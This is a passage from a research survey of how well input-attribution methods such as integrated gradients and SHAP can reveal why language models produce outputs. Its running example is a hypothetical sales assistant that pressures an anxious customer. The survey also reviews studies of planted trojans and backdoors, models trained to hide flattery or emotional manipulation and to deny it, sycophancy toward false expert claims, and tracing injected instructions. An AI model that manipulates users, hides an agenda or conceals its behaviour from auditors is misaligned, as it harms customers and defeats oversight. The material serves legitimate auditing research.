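In *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, Nguyen (2026) argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until someone specifies five things: the model score to explain, what to hold fixed, the target output, the process that generated it, and which features can receive credit. Nguyen calls this specification an *attribution contract*. In one example, a model translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir." If every earlier word can receive credit for "noir", much of the credit goes to "Le chien est". If only the prompt can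 receive credit, most of it goes to "black".

Nguyen measured the effect by applying integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, as it answered 120 factual questions. When all earlier words could receive credit, the model's own generated words received 29%, the question 25% and the system prompt 10%. The remaining 36% went to formatting tokens, mostly a start-of-text marker that has no content. Nguyen uses the term *self-attribution fallacy* for reading such scores as an explanation in terms of the prompt. An auditor who made this mistake with the boot reply might conclude that the sales target hardly mattered, because "Only two left" received most of the credit for "don't risk it".

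When the generated words were excluded, only about half of the five highest-scoring prompt tokens stayed the same. The ranking of prompt tokens also changed depending on whether attribution was computed for the same word's logit, probability or log-probability, with rank correlations between 0.47 and 0.62. The answers were at most 16 tokens long, so the proportions could be quite different in a sales chat.

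For the boot reply, attribution should target the whole scarcity line and give credit only to parts of the prompt. Explaining "don't risk it" alone, with "Only two left" held fixed, would miss the prompt's effect on the first half of the line. Nguyen also points out that a test of scores for a complete reply should recalculate the probability of that same reply. Generating a new reply after each deletion, as MExGen does with text-only models, measures something else.

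### Why this wording and not another

The probability of "Only two left, don't risk it" depends on much more than the assistant's willingness to apply pressure, including the line's language, its length, and how well it suits a conversation about something for sale. Deleting the product description might make the line less likely simply because the conversation would no longer be about a product. Attribution would then credit the description for a pushy reply, even though the same deletion might make a calm reply less likely too.

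In *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, Yin and Neubig (2022) dealt with this problem by explaining why a model predicted one word instead of another. They gave GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, the prompt "Can you stop the dog from" and it predicted "barking". Ordinary saliency scores tend to highlight the word just before the prediction, here "from", which mainly shows that a verb ending in "-ing" has to follow. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model had predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the scores highlighted "dog". When the alternative was "walking", the scores highlighted "stop".

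The method subtracts the effect on the alternative from the effect on the chosen word. If q(y) is the model's output for the chosen word y, q(y′) is its output for the alternative y′, and the subscript −i means that the software has blanked out input word i, the contrastive score is

[q(y) − q₋ᵢ(y)] − [q(y′) − q₋ᵢ(y′)]

Anything that raises or lowers both words equally cancels out. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) had already taken a similar approach to classifiers, identifying both the label a feature supports and the alternative it counts against.

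Yin and Neubig tested the idea on pairs of sentences in which they knew which word should determine the grammar, such as "teenagers" in "Many teenagers were helping themselves." Contrastive scores identified that word more reliably overall than ordinary scores, which were not always better than random numbers. For most of the methods they tried, the advantage grew with the distance between that word and the predicted one. This is encouraging for the boot shop, where the sales target may come long before the reply, but choosing a persuasive line is much less clear-cut than choosing between "themselves" and "herself".

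To explain a whole line, an auditor can add up the log-probabilities of its tokens, do the same for an alternative line, and subtract:

log-odds = log p(scarcity line | prompt) − log p(neutral line | prompt)

The choice of neutral line determines what the scores explain. The scarcity line differs from "Of course, take a week" in both its stock claim and its pressure, so the scores would mix the reasons for the two. "Only two left, but take a week if you need it" would isolate the pressure better. An auditor should try several alternatives, because a result that depends on one sentence would be weak evidence about the assistant's preference for pressure.

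### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose the boot assistant's prompt has three parts that can receive credit. S is the sales target in the hidden instructions, U is the user's statement that she feels anxious, and F is a set of facts about the boots' leather and lining. Her question about waiting a week stays in every version so the assistant always has something to answer. The auditor measures the log-odds of the scarcity line over a neutral line for each combination of S, U and F, and finds that including F never changes them.

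| Parts in the prompt | Log-odds | Scarcity line compared with neutral line |
|---|---|---|
| neither S nor U | −2 | about 7 times less likely |
| S only | 0 | equally likely |
| U only | −1 | about 3 times less likely |
| S and U | 3 | about 20 times more likely |

Since F changes nothing, only the order of S and U matters. In half of all orders, S comes before U and raises the log-odds from −2 to 0, a change of 2. In the other half, S comes after U and raises them from −1 to 3, a change of 4. U raises them by 1 when it comes before S and by 3 when it comes after.

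- S = (2 + 4) / 2 = 3
- U = (1 + 3) / 2 = 2
- F = 0

The scores add up to 5, the total rise from −2 to 3. But S and U on their own would account for a rise of only 2 + 1 = 3. The other 2 comes from having them together, and the Shapley formula gives half of it to each. Someone who saw only the final scores would not know that the assistant rarely used the scarcity line on anxious customers until the shop gave it a target.

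The other methods treat the joint effect of S and U differently. A linear model fitted to all the versions with equal weights also has coefficients of 3, 2 and 0, but it predicts 2.5 for the full prompt, whose true value is 3. Deleting one part at a time from the full prompt gives S a score of 4 and U a score of 3. These scores add up to 7 because they count the joint effect twice.

If these were real measurements, they would be good evidence that the sales target and the customer's anxiety both made the scarcity line more likely relative to the neutral one, and that the facts about leather did not. They would not show why, because very different assistants could produce the same table.

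Imagine an assistant that exploits anxiety. Its log-odds of using the scarcity line are the weight it gives to a sale times the line's effect on the chance of a sale, minus 3 for its general tendency to avoid such lines. The weight is 1 without a sales target (S) and 3 with one. The effect is 1 for a calm customer and 2 for an anxious one (U). The log-odds are therefore 1 × 1 − 3 = −2 with neither S nor U, 3 × 1 − 3 = 0 with S alone, 1 × 2 − 3 = −1 with U alone, and 3 × 2 − 3 = 3 with both.

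Another assistant only matches the tone of the conversation. Its log-odds start at −2, rise by 2 when its instructions contain sales language and rise by 1 when the customer sounds worried. They rise by another 2 when both are true, because scarcity lines were especially common in such conversations in its training data. The log-odds for the four cases are therefore also −2, 0, −1 and 3. This assistant makes no estimate of whether the customer will buy, yet its Shapley scores are identical to those of the assistant that exploits her. More runs or a better approximation would not distinguish the two, since the scores in this example are already exact.

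### A theorem about what the scores can show

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that there are limits to what attribution can show even about a model's behaviour, leaving aside the reasons for it. They consider someone who wants to know how the output would respond to a small change in one feature. The person has to choose between two possibilities, such as "the output would rise" and "the output would stay the same", using only the attribution scores.

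The theorem covers any method that is complete and *linear*. Linear here means that when a model adds up separate effects of its features, the method gives each feature the same score it would have alone. SHAP and integrated gradients both qualify. The theorem also requires that the feature can vary around its current value and that the baseline includes values outside the range of interest. The class of possible models must include functions that behave in either way inside that range and follow straight lines outside it. Neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

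Under these conditions, every rule for deciding from the scores satisfies

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Sensitivity is how often the rule detects a behaviour that is present, and specificity is how often it correctly reports that the behaviour is absent. Both rates are for the worst case in the class of models. Flipping a coin gives 50% for each, so the rule can do no better than guessing.

A feature can have the same attribution score in two models that respond differently when it changes. Suppose the only feature is the customer's anxiety on a scale from 0 to 10, the baseline is 0 and this customer is at 5. Completeness forces the score to equal the output at 5 minus the output at 0. Model A's log-odds are 0 at the baseline and stay at 3 for anxiety levels between 4 and 6. Model B's log-odds are also 0 at the baseline and 3 at an anxiety of 5, but between 4 and 6 they rise by 1 for every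 extra point of anxiety. Anxiety therefore scores 3 in both models, but only model B would apply less pressure if the customer sounded slightly calmer.

The proof generalises this trick. Bilodeau and colleagues fix any behaviour near the input, then change the function elsewhere to give the score any value they want. With more features, they use models that add up separate effects, and linearity lets them adjust each score independently. They can therefore always find two models that differ in exactly the behaviour in question but have the same scores.

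This result describes the worst case, but the problem is not confined to unusual models. Bilodeau and colleagues also analysed a family of curves too simple for the main theorem to apply. For a curve picked at random, the sign of a complete and linear score is wrong about whether the output is rising or falling at least a quarter of the time. In their experiments on trained networks, SHAP and integrated gradients did about as well as guessing on almost every task. This finding should be considered alongside the tests in which researchers planted the true cause.

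The theorem does not cover LIME or plain gradients, which are not complete, and Bilodeau and colleagues prove that a plain gradient can answer questions about sufficiently small changes. The theorem also does not imply that SHAP scores are always wrong. They are informative for a linear model, and other knowledge about a model could make them informative too. Finally, the theorem does not apply directly to the boot example, because each part of the prompt is either present or absent. The auditor has measured every combination in that example, and the remaining uncertainty is about the assistant's reasons.

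Nguyen found another exception in OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through a few of its many sub-networks. As integrated gradients moves from the baseline to the real input, the model switches abruptly between sub-networks, and the gradients do not capture these switches. Even with 200 steps along the path, the scores missed a median of 47% of the change in output. Holding the choice of sub-networks constant reduced this to 17%. The method is therefore not complete on this model, and the theorem does not apply. The scores still beat random rankings for 91% of the generated tokens when Nguyen deleted the top-ranked inputs and for 78% when he restored them.

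### Asking the specific question

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what you want to know about a model, then running it on inputs that answer that question. They prove that, if the output cannot change too abruptly, testing enough randomly chosen inputs will show with near certainty whether a feature matters. In an example with ten features, detecting a small effect more than 90% of the time takes about 20,000 runs, and that number grows exponentially with the number of features. An auditor with a few specific questions about one reply needs far fewer runs.

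If the shop owner wants to know whether deleting the sales target would stop the pressure, the auditor can run the prompt without S. The log-odds fall from 3 to −1, which makes the neutral line about three times as likely as the scarcity line. This drop of 4 is larger than S's Shapley score of 3 because the score also averages in the effect of S when the customer has not mentioned feeling anxious. The owner doesn't need that average to decide what to do about this customer. To find out whether a slightly calmer message would get a gentler answer, the auditor can rewrite the customer's message at several levels of worry and compare the log-odds.

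The question about aim needs a prompt that is not in the table. Ward and colleagues' test of intent fixes the outcome, so the auditor can add a note that the customer's employer has already bought her the boots. For the exploiting assistant, the scarcity line's effect on the chance of a sale falls to 0, and the log-odds drop to 3 × 0 − 3 = −3. The prompt still contains sales language and a worried customer, so the assistant that matches tone stays at 3. The control note about the newsletter should leave both at 3. The two assistants had identical attribution scores, but this one fact about consequences separates their log-odds by 6.

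A real assistant's log-odds would not separate so neatly, so the auditor would have to vary the wording of the notes and check whether the drop persists. If the shop's supplier does not provide token probabilities, the auditor can generate a few hundred replies with each note and count how many apply pressure, though someone then has to judge which ones do.

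## Tests in which the true cause was planted

Nobody knows the true cause of a real assistant's reply, so there is nothing to check an explanation against. Researchers therefore plant a cause. They train a model to rely on something it should ignore, confirm that it does, and test whether an explanation method reveals it. Ideally, the people reading the explanations don't know what to look for, much like a shop owner who wonders whether a supplier's assistant has a hidden agenda.

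A method can do well on one part of such a test and badly on another. It may highlight the planted cause in an input that contains it but give no hint of it in other inputs. It may also falsely highlight the same thing in a clean model that ignores it.

### A hospital tag and a blurred background

Most of the early tests used image classifiers. In *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) asked whether explanations would alert an engineer to a spurious signal she didn't know her model relied on. In their hypothetical example, she receives a model that detects arthritis in knee X-rays but relies on a hospital tag that appears in some of the images.

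To find out, they altered real images: hand X-rays sorted by bone age, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In one version they pasted a hospital tag onto the X-rays of all the pre-puberty children. In others the false cue was a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They then added the cue to images that a model had placed in other classes, and counted how often the model switched to the class that went with the cue. They classed a model as defective if it switched more than 85% of the time, and as clean if it switched less than 10% of the time for every cue.

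They tested three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution produced heat maps of the important pixels. Concept activation measured how sensitive a class was to a concept the user had to supply, such as "hospital tag" or "wrist". Training-point ranking used influence functions to list the training images that most affected a prediction.

For the heat maps, the researchers used a score of visual similarity in which 0.2–0.4 is weak, 0.5–0.7 is moderate and anything above 0.75 is high. These are the results for the hospital tag in the bone-age task:

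| Comparison | Plain gradient | Integrated gradients | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defective model's map of a tagged image, against an ideal map showing only the tag | 0.65 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Defective model's map of an untagged image, against the clean model's map | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| Clean model's map of a tagged image, against the same ideal map | 0.56 | 0.46 | 0.61 |

The top row is encouraging because the maps highlighted the tag when it was there. In the bottom row, maps of the clean model also highlighted the tag to a fair degree, although that model ignored it. The equivalent scores in the dog task were 0.73–0.81. These false alarms could easily lead an engineer who suspected the tag to reject a sound model.

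Adebayo and colleagues conclude from the middle row that an engineer with only untagged images could not have detected the problem from the maps. The numbers support this less clearly, because 0.35 and 0.37 are weak similarity by their own guide, so the two models' maps did differ. But the engineer has no clean copy of the model for comparison, and a map of an untagged image cannot highlight a tag. Every attribution method performed poorly with the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about the blur.

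Concept activation detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and it was less prone to false alarms. It missed the blur, and testing only medical concepts such as the wrist revealed no problem. Training-point ranking responded to all three cues, but only if the engineer happened to ask about an image that contained the cue.

The researchers also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model before, to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Among people not warned about false cues, the median rating for a defective model was 4 with predictions alone and 3 with any of the explanations, so the explanations made people more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the model. Among people who were warned, only the group using concept activation rejected the defective model, with a median of 2. The median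 with heat maps stayed at 3.

An auditor who already suspects the boot shop's sales target can delete it and rerun the assistant. Attribution would be more useful if it helped her find causes she didn't already suspect, but these methods did worst at that task.

### Evidence that people cannot see

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations might contain evidence that people overlook, and replaced the human judge with a classifier. For each planted cue, they trained 100 image models that relied on it and 100 that did not. The classifier learned from the explanations of 70 models of each kind, then had to sort explanations from the remaining 60 by whether the model relied on the cue.

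Using heat maps from integrated gradients, the classifier was right 72–83% of the time on one set of simple shapes and 99–100% on another, compared with 50% for guessing. The lowest score in each set came from a cue made of noise spread over the whole image, which is closer to a blur than to a tag. On the second set, the classifier was at least 98% accurate even for images that lacked the cue and belonged to an unrelated class, although a person would see nothing odd in those heat maps.

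This supports the idea that explanations contain information about a hidden cue, but it doesn't help the engineer much, because the classifier had learned from models with the same planted cue and someone had to label which ones were defective. To do the same, the boot shop would have to train dozens of assistants with a secret agenda and dozens without, then hope that the real assistant's agenda resembles the planted one. Jiang and colleagues' text classifiers had a similar weakness with concealed goals.

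### Planted triggers in a larger image model

In *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) planted 12 *trojans* in an image classifier with 1,000 categories. A trojan is a learned link between a trigger and a wrong answer. Four triggers were small patches, such as a smiley face that made the model answer "bullfrog". Four were ordinary objects, such as a fork, which made the model answer "cicada". The other four were visual styles, such as wood grain, applied to the whole image.

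The researchers tested 16 attribution tools on an easy version of the task, using images that already contained a patch. They measured how well each tool's map matched the patch's true position, and compared it with an edge detector, which outlines shapes without using any information about the model. Occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in output, was the only tool that consistently beat the edge detector. Plain saliency, LIME, Shapley value sampling and two other methods did modestly better than the edge detector on average, but integrated gradients and Kernel SHAP did not.

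Occlusion's success is mildly encouraging for auditors who delete whole phrases from a prompt, since the procedures are similar. But Casper and colleagues note that occlusion is known to work poorly when the cause is very small, very large or made up of separate features.

They also tested nine *feature synthesis* tools, which generate or search for images that push the model toward a given answer and so don't need examples of the trigger. In surveys of 1,000 people, participants used the tools' images to try to pick the true trigger from eight options. The best result was 49% correct, compared with 12.5% for guessing. No tool reliably helped people identify the style triggers.

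Casper, Yun and colleagues (2024), in *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition*, report that one entry beat this record. The organisers had also kept four object triggers secret, and two of the five entries identified all of them: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. Both compared the altered model with a clean one, which a shop owner could do only if the supplier provided an earlier version of the assistant. The style triggers remained hard to identify.

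### Planted causes in language models

Attribution scores on words are easier to interpret than patches of colour on an image, but they can still be unreliable. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which one method gave "eastwood" the highest score of any word and two others gave it the lowest, for the same model and prediction.

To find out which attribution methods to trust, Bastings and colleagues trained text classifiers on examples in which a made-up token, or a combination of two, determined the label. These classifiers were at least 99.7% accurate on test examples with the planted shortcut, while classifiers without that training were at chance, so the shortcut was clearly the cause of the predictions. Some popular versions of the attribution methods performed poorly even on simple shortcuts, and details such as whether to explain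 a logit or a probability could make a significant difference. The researchers planted only words because attribution methods assign scores to words, and they mention earlier findings that such scores may be insufficient for anything more abstract.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) ran a similar test on GPT-2. They inserted one actor's name into a small share of negative film reviews and another actor's name into a small share of positive ones. When the names appeared in 0.3% of the training reviews, adding the name planted in negative reviews to positive reviews reduced the model's accuracy on them from 84% to 54%. LIME and a new method that traces the answer through the model's attention heads both distinguished the planted names from random names better than integrated gradients did. But the researchers already knew which names to check, so the test doesn't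 show whether these methods would reveal a shortcut nobody suspected.

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) comes closest among newer tests to planting a hidden agenda. It is a set of 56 language models with 14 planted behaviours, including flattery, self-promotion and steering conversations so that the user becomes emotionally attached. The researchers also trained the models not to confess to these behaviours. An AI investigator then questioned each model, with or without an extra tool, and made ten guesses about its planted behaviour.

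With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The best tool raised this to 58.0% by using another model to write many openings for the target to continue. Tools that read or changed activations helped with some models, but none matched the best prompting tools. Flattery, self-promotion and emotional bonding were easy to find by chatting because they appeared in ordinary replies.

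Sheshadri and colleagues did not test LIME, SHAP or any other input attribution method, and one would probably not have helped with most of these behaviours. A model that flatters everyone does so because of its training, not because of any part of the prompt. Attribution might help with another planted behaviour, giving only positive feedback to researchers at Anthropic. If a user mentioned working there, those words might score highly, but an auditor would first need a conversation in which someone mentioned it. The method in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) avoids this problem by briefly retraining the model on a small fixed dataset, which can bring out a hidden behaviour without its trigger. Nobody has yet compared it properly with other methods.

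False alarms are also a problem with language models. In *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026), an AI auditor read 50 answers from a model and had to identify the model's hidden quirk, if it had one. When the model was told not to deny having goals, the auditor correctly reported no quirk in only 8% of trials with an unmodified Llama model. The auditor usually described an imaginary goal of maximising user engagement. This is worrying for anyone looking for persuasive intent, because an auditor would expect to find that kind of goal.

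High attribution scores can also be misleading for a model's internal features. *LLM Forensics* (2026) applied gradient attribution to these features in language models with a planted trigger for French output. In late layers, a feature could score highly because it helped produce the French words, even when changing it did not control the planted behaviour.

The older pattern therefore partly holds. Attribution can confirm that a suspected word influenced a language model's output, though less reliably than its popularity suggests. There is little evidence that it can reveal a cause that nobody suspected, partly because the newer tests for hidden behaviour have mostly used other tools.

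### Real causes may be harder to find

A planted cause tends to be unusually strong, so Casper and colleagues warned that trojans may be much easier to find than real faults. Sheshadri and colleagues make a similar point about behaviours that come from narrow fine-tuning. The researchers in these tests were also not trying to fool the explanation methods, but Slack and colleagues (2020, cited by Adebayo and colleagues) showed that whoever builds a system can make its explanations misleading.

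*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) tested how well success with planted behaviours carries over to natural ones. The researchers' software searched ordinary conversations for surprising behaviour and edited the prompts to find out what caused it. Google's Gemma 3, for example, misdescribed a piece of code in 26 of 30 replies, but in only 1 of 30 after the software renamed two parameters that had been called "max" and "min". An AI agent then predicted whether a given edit would change a behaviour. Three tools that read activations did not improve its predictions, although all three had helped in earlier tests with planted behaviours.

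Karvonen and colleagues excluded any tool that alters the prompt, which rules out LIME and SHAP, because such a tool could run the experiment that the agent was supposed to predict. Their result is therefore not evidence against input attribution, but it does suggest that editing the prompt is a good way to find triggers in real behaviour, at a cost of roughly $1–2 per investigation.

### Is a persuasive aim like a blurred background?

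A persuasive aim can be spread across several words, as a blur is spread across an image, leaving a heat map no single spot to highlight. The boot customer's hesitation, for instance, comes from "anxious", "so much" and "wait a week" together. *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026) measured how much influence an analysis can miss by scoring parts of a text separately. It divided prompts for AI agents into eight parts and tested every combination. Parts that the agent had no authority to act on accounted for 14.9% of the influence on its next action when scored one at a time, but 34.5% when the analysis took combinations of three into account.

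Attribution is even less reliable when something has been left out. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) used pairs of sentences that differed by a known insertion or deletion, and scored GPT-2's internal features. Attribution located inserted sentiment with an AUROC of 0.79, but scored only 0.52 for deletions, barely better than guessing. The comparison is loose, because these deletions were in the model's input, while the boot assistant would be leaving tomorrow's delivery out of its reply. Still, the result gives no reason to expect attribution to detect omissions.

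An aim learned in training can be harder for attribution to reveal than a blur, because the blur is in the image, while the aim may not appear anywhere in the prompt. A sales target in the hidden instructions is more like the hospital tag, since anyone who can read the instructions can see it.

The planted causes were also triggers and habits, not aims. Researchers trained even the model that fosters emotional attachment on examples or descriptions of that behaviour, and the investigator succeeded by naming the behaviour. Neither the training nor the investigator's success shows that the model chooses its words because they will make the user attached. A planted test of intent would need two assistants that write the same replies to ordinary customers, one trained to get sales and the other trained only to copy the wording. Ward and colleagues' test, in which the sale is already settled,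 could confirm that the planting had worked. An auditor would then have to use the explanation method to identify which assistant was trained to get sales.

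## Input attribution applied to sycophancy and injected instructions

Input attribution should work best when a known part of the prompt pushes a model toward a particular answer. This happens in sycophancy, when someone asserts a wrong answer and the model agrees, and when a hidden instruction in a document makes the model write something its user didn't ask for. Researchers have used attribution on both, with some success. In these experiments, though, something in the prompt sways the model, whereas in the boot shop the assistant's reply sways a customer.

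### Experts who give the wrong answer

Nguyen, Kamruzzaman and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Level Diagnosis of Sycophancy in LLMs with Attribution-Guided Steering*, used integrated gradients to find out which parts of a prompt lead a model to accept an expert's wrong answer. They assembled each prompt from separate blocks:

- a scaffold, such as a teacher introducing a question to a class, and the closing words "My answer is"
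- a biography of an invented expert, with a title and a university
- the expert's claim, always in the form "The correct answer is A, as explained by renowned authority in the latest research"
- a question with four possible answers

The 285 questions came from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 academic subjects. The researchers paired each question with each of its three wrong answers, which made 855 prompts. They arranged the blocks in six ways, four with one expert and two with two experts. They ran every prompt in all six arrangements on five models with about 8 billion parameters each (Qwen3, and Llama 3.0 and 3.1 with and without instruction tuning), which gave 25,650 answers. They did not try larger models because integrated gradients requires many passes through the model for each answer.

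An answer was sycophantic if it matched the expert's wrong claim and resistant if it was correct. To compare the two kinds, the researchers calculated an Authority Share Index:

ASI = A / (A + Q)

A is the sum of the positive attribution scores in the expert's biography and claim, and Q is the same sum for the question and its options. The index ignores negative scores and the scaffold. If A is 6 and Q is 4, the index is 0.6.

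The average index was higher for sycophantic answers than for resistant ones in 29 of the 30 combinations of model and arrangement, and the difference was statistically significant in 24. The largest gap was 1.74 standard deviations. The effect was much weaker for the two Llama 3.1 models, each of which had a significant difference in only three of six arrangements.

Nguyen and colleagues also divided the expert's share of the attribution between the claim and the biography. In four of the five models, the claim received more of that share when the answer was sycophantic. They conclude that models respond more to the claim than to the credentials. But the claim itself mentions a "renowned authority", so the division doesn't fully separate the two.

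This setting is close to ideal for input attribution. The answer is one letter, so none of the attribution can go to words the model generated earlier, and the researchers knew which sentence was false. A shop owner who wanted to know whether an assistant was repeating a supplier's claim about its boots might reasonably start with a similar index.

### Why the index is higher when the model agrees

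The index scores how much the input contributed to whichever letter the model chose, which makes sycophantic and resistant answers harder to compare. Suppose the expert says A and the right answer is B. The expert's claim presumably gets a positive score if the model answers A, and probably a negative one if it answers B. Because the index discards negative scores, it would count the claim only when the model answers A.

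In a simplified example with invented numbers, the expert's claim adds 3 to the model's score for A and subtracts 1 from its score for B, whatever the question. A hard question adds 2 to each, so A wins by 5 to 1 and the index is 3 / (3 + 2) = 0.6. An easy question adds 2 to A and 8 to B, so B wins by 7 to 5 and the index is 0 / (0 + 8) = 0. The index changed because the model knew more about the easy question, even though the claim had the same effect on the scores both times.

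A contrastive target, such as the score for A minus the score for B, would avoid this problem because the claim would contribute 4 in both cases. Real resistant answers do not have an index of zero, since some of the expert's words still get positive scores, but the bias should be in the same direction. This bias makes the gap in 29 of 30 combinations weaker evidence that the expert had more influence on the sycophantic answers.

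The validation reported in the appendices confirms that the software reconstructed every prompt exactly and assigned each token to the right block. These checks are necessary, but they do not test whether the attribution scores are right. Some choices also made a large difference to the results. The index separated the two kinds of answer significantly in 57 of 75 configurations, while a version that included negative scores did so in 31. The researchers prefer the first version partly because the second can divide by a number close to zero.

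In instruction-tuned Llama 3.1, the first token of the prompt had the highest score of any token in 37% of answers, although it carried no information about the question or the expert. In one Qwen3 example, the opening word "The" scored three times as high as the next token. Leaving the scaffold out of the index removes most of this problem, and the researchers also varied the opening text as a check.

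The study's most direct evidence of influence comes from changing the prompts, which doesn't require attribution. When one expert claimed a wrong answer, the models gave that answer 62% of the time on average, and with two experts they did so 79% of the time. Reordering the blocks also changed the result by up to 9.9 percentage points. The paper describes this as moving the claim from before the question to after it, but its appendix lists the question first in both arrangements, so the reordering may only have changed whether the claim or the biography came last.

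None of these rates is compared with a baseline without an expert. Some of the answers the study counts as sycophantic must be ordinary mistakes that happened to match the claim.

### Using the scores to reduce sycophancy

Nguyen and colleagues then used the attribution scores to change the models' behaviour. For each of up to 50 sycophantic answers, they replaced the five highest-scoring tokens in the prompt with blanks and recorded how the activations changed just before the answer. They used the average change as a steering direction, which reduced sycophancy in all 30 combinations. In the best case, instruction-tuned Llama 3.0 with two experts, it fell from 96% to 25%.

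This result doesn't establish that attribution had found the cause, because a broken model would also score 25%. A model that always answered A would match the expert on about a quarter of the prompts, since A is wrong for roughly three-quarters of the questions, and for each of those the expert claims A in one of the three prompts. Random guessing gives the same rate. Several of the best results were between 24% and 26%, and three of them, from two different models, were exactly 24.3%.

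The paper does not report accuracy after steering, which would show whether the models had started answering correctly or had stopped using the question. The researchers also chose the steering strength that gave the lowest sycophancy rate on 72 of the evaluation prompts, which would favour a setting that disabled the model. The published formula is also puzzling because it adds the direction that the influential tokens contributed, when one would expect to subtract it to weaken their influence.

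The steering result shows that the intervention changed the answers, but it isn't yet evidence that the attribution was right. Steering with random directions of the same strength would be a useful comparison.

### What swayed the model and what it was aiming at

Even a perfect version of this study would not show intent. A model might agree with the expert to please someone, or because it treats the expert's word as evidence, which is often sensible when the question is hard. It might also simply copy the letter that the prompt called correct. The claim could get a high attribution score in all three cases.

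Ward and colleagues' test of intent suggests a way to tell whether a model agrees with an expert to win approval or because it is copying or weighing evidence. An auditor could add to the prompt that the expert has already approved the model's work and will never see this answer. The model should then agree less often if it was seeking approval, and as often as before otherwise.

The study would also be harder to repeat with free text such as the boot reply, because there is no correct letter to compare it with.

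### Causal experiments inside the model

A more direct way to find out what influences an answer is to change the input and see whether the answer changes. *When Truth Is Overridden* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of user opinions this way, also on MMLU. When the user wrote "I believe the right answer is" followed by a wrong letter, seven models agreed 63.7% of the time on average. Describing the user as a beginner, an intermediate or an expert changed no model's rate by more than 4.4%.

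This supports, by varying the credentials instead of scoring them, Nguyen and colleagues' conclusion that the assertion matters more than the credentials. The situations differ because in one the user claims expertise and in the other the prompt describes a third party. That difference may matter, since Wang and colleagues found that "I believe" produced more agreement than "They believe", by 13.6% on average.

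They then looked for the effect inside two of the models. Llama 3.1 normally began to favor the correct answer around layers 16–19 of 32, but when the user had stated an opinion, this preference never became strong. They also tried *activation patching*, which means running the model on one prompt while substituting activations from another. Llama's sycophancy fell by 36% when they put activations from the opinion-free prompt into the run with the opinion, and it rose when they did the reverse. But they made the swap at the last layer, where the answer is nearly complete, so the result reveals little about how the opinion took effect.

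Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026) traced the process in more detail in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*. They gave four families of open models factual questions, each with a passage that argued for a wrong answer by appealing to logic, credibility or emotion. They kept only the cases where the model answered correctly without the passage and gave the intended wrong answer with it. This excludes ordinary mistakes, which Nguyen and colleagues' counts include.

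The effect went mainly through a few *attention heads*, the components that control which earlier tokens a model draws on at each step. In Llama 3, one head in layer 17 had the greatest effect. It copied whichever answer option it attended to, and the persuasive passage redirected it from the correct option to the wrong one. When the researchers restored only the head's original attention pattern, the probability of the correct answer rose by 42 points on average. Restoring the head's whole output raised that probability by 47 points, so the change in attention accounts for most of the head's effect.

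Sun and colleagues traced the chain back to the prompt. Heads in earlier layers attended to keywords in the passage, such as "Nigeria" in one example, and changed a single feature of the answer options that determined where the later head attended. To test each link, the researchers replaced the keywords with anonymous placeholders and swapped activations between the two versions.

They also trained a small correction to the heads. It raised accuracy on persuasive prompts by 12–41 points and left at least 95% of the models' decisions unchanged on ordinary prompts they had answered correctly. Reversing the correction made the models less accurate under persuasion, and applying a similar correction to random heads had almost no effect. The attribution-based steering lacked these checks. The correction was less precise in a second task, where the models chose the best of four web sources and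 one could contain an instruction to favour it. When none did, the correction left only 68–82% of the models' decisions unchanged.

This work shows that a keyword can have a high attribution score because it changes which tokens an attention head attends to, and the head then copies information from those tokens. Neither step requires the model to represent how its answer will affect a reader. Sun and colleagues tested only multiple-choice answers, and other behaviour might depend on such a representation. But their example shows that persuasive text can change a model's answer, and the model can repeat the text's conclusion, without any aim that researchers could identify.

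### Tracing a bad output to its source

A more practical success of attribution is *context traceback*, which means finding the passage that caused a known bad output. In 2024, Google's AI search summaries suggested adding glue to pizza sauce to keep the cheese on, based on a joke in a Reddit comment. A developer with that answer and the pages the model had read could use attribution to find the comment.

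Models may read hundreds of passages at once, and Shapley values require a great deal of computation at that length. *TracLLM* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) reduces the computation with a search. To find the five most influential passages, it divides the text into at most ten groups and scores each group's contribution to the output. It keeps the five highest-scoring groups, splits them in half and scores the halves, and continues until each group is a single passage.

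TracLLM also averages only the largest 20% of each passage's measured contributions, because averaging over every order would dilute the effect of a passage that matters only when another is present. For example, "Alice is taller than Bob" helps compare Alice and Charlie only alongside "Bob is taller than Charlie". TracLLM then combines three attribution methods by taking each passage's highest score.

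*AttnTrace* (Wang, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is a faster method that uses the model's attention weights, which indicate how much each output token draws on each input token. A plain average of these weights worked less well, because most tokens in a passage carry little information and attention spreads out when several passages support the same output. AttnTrace therefore averages the weights of only the five most-attended tokens in each passage, and repeats the measurement on 30 random selections of 40% of the passages.

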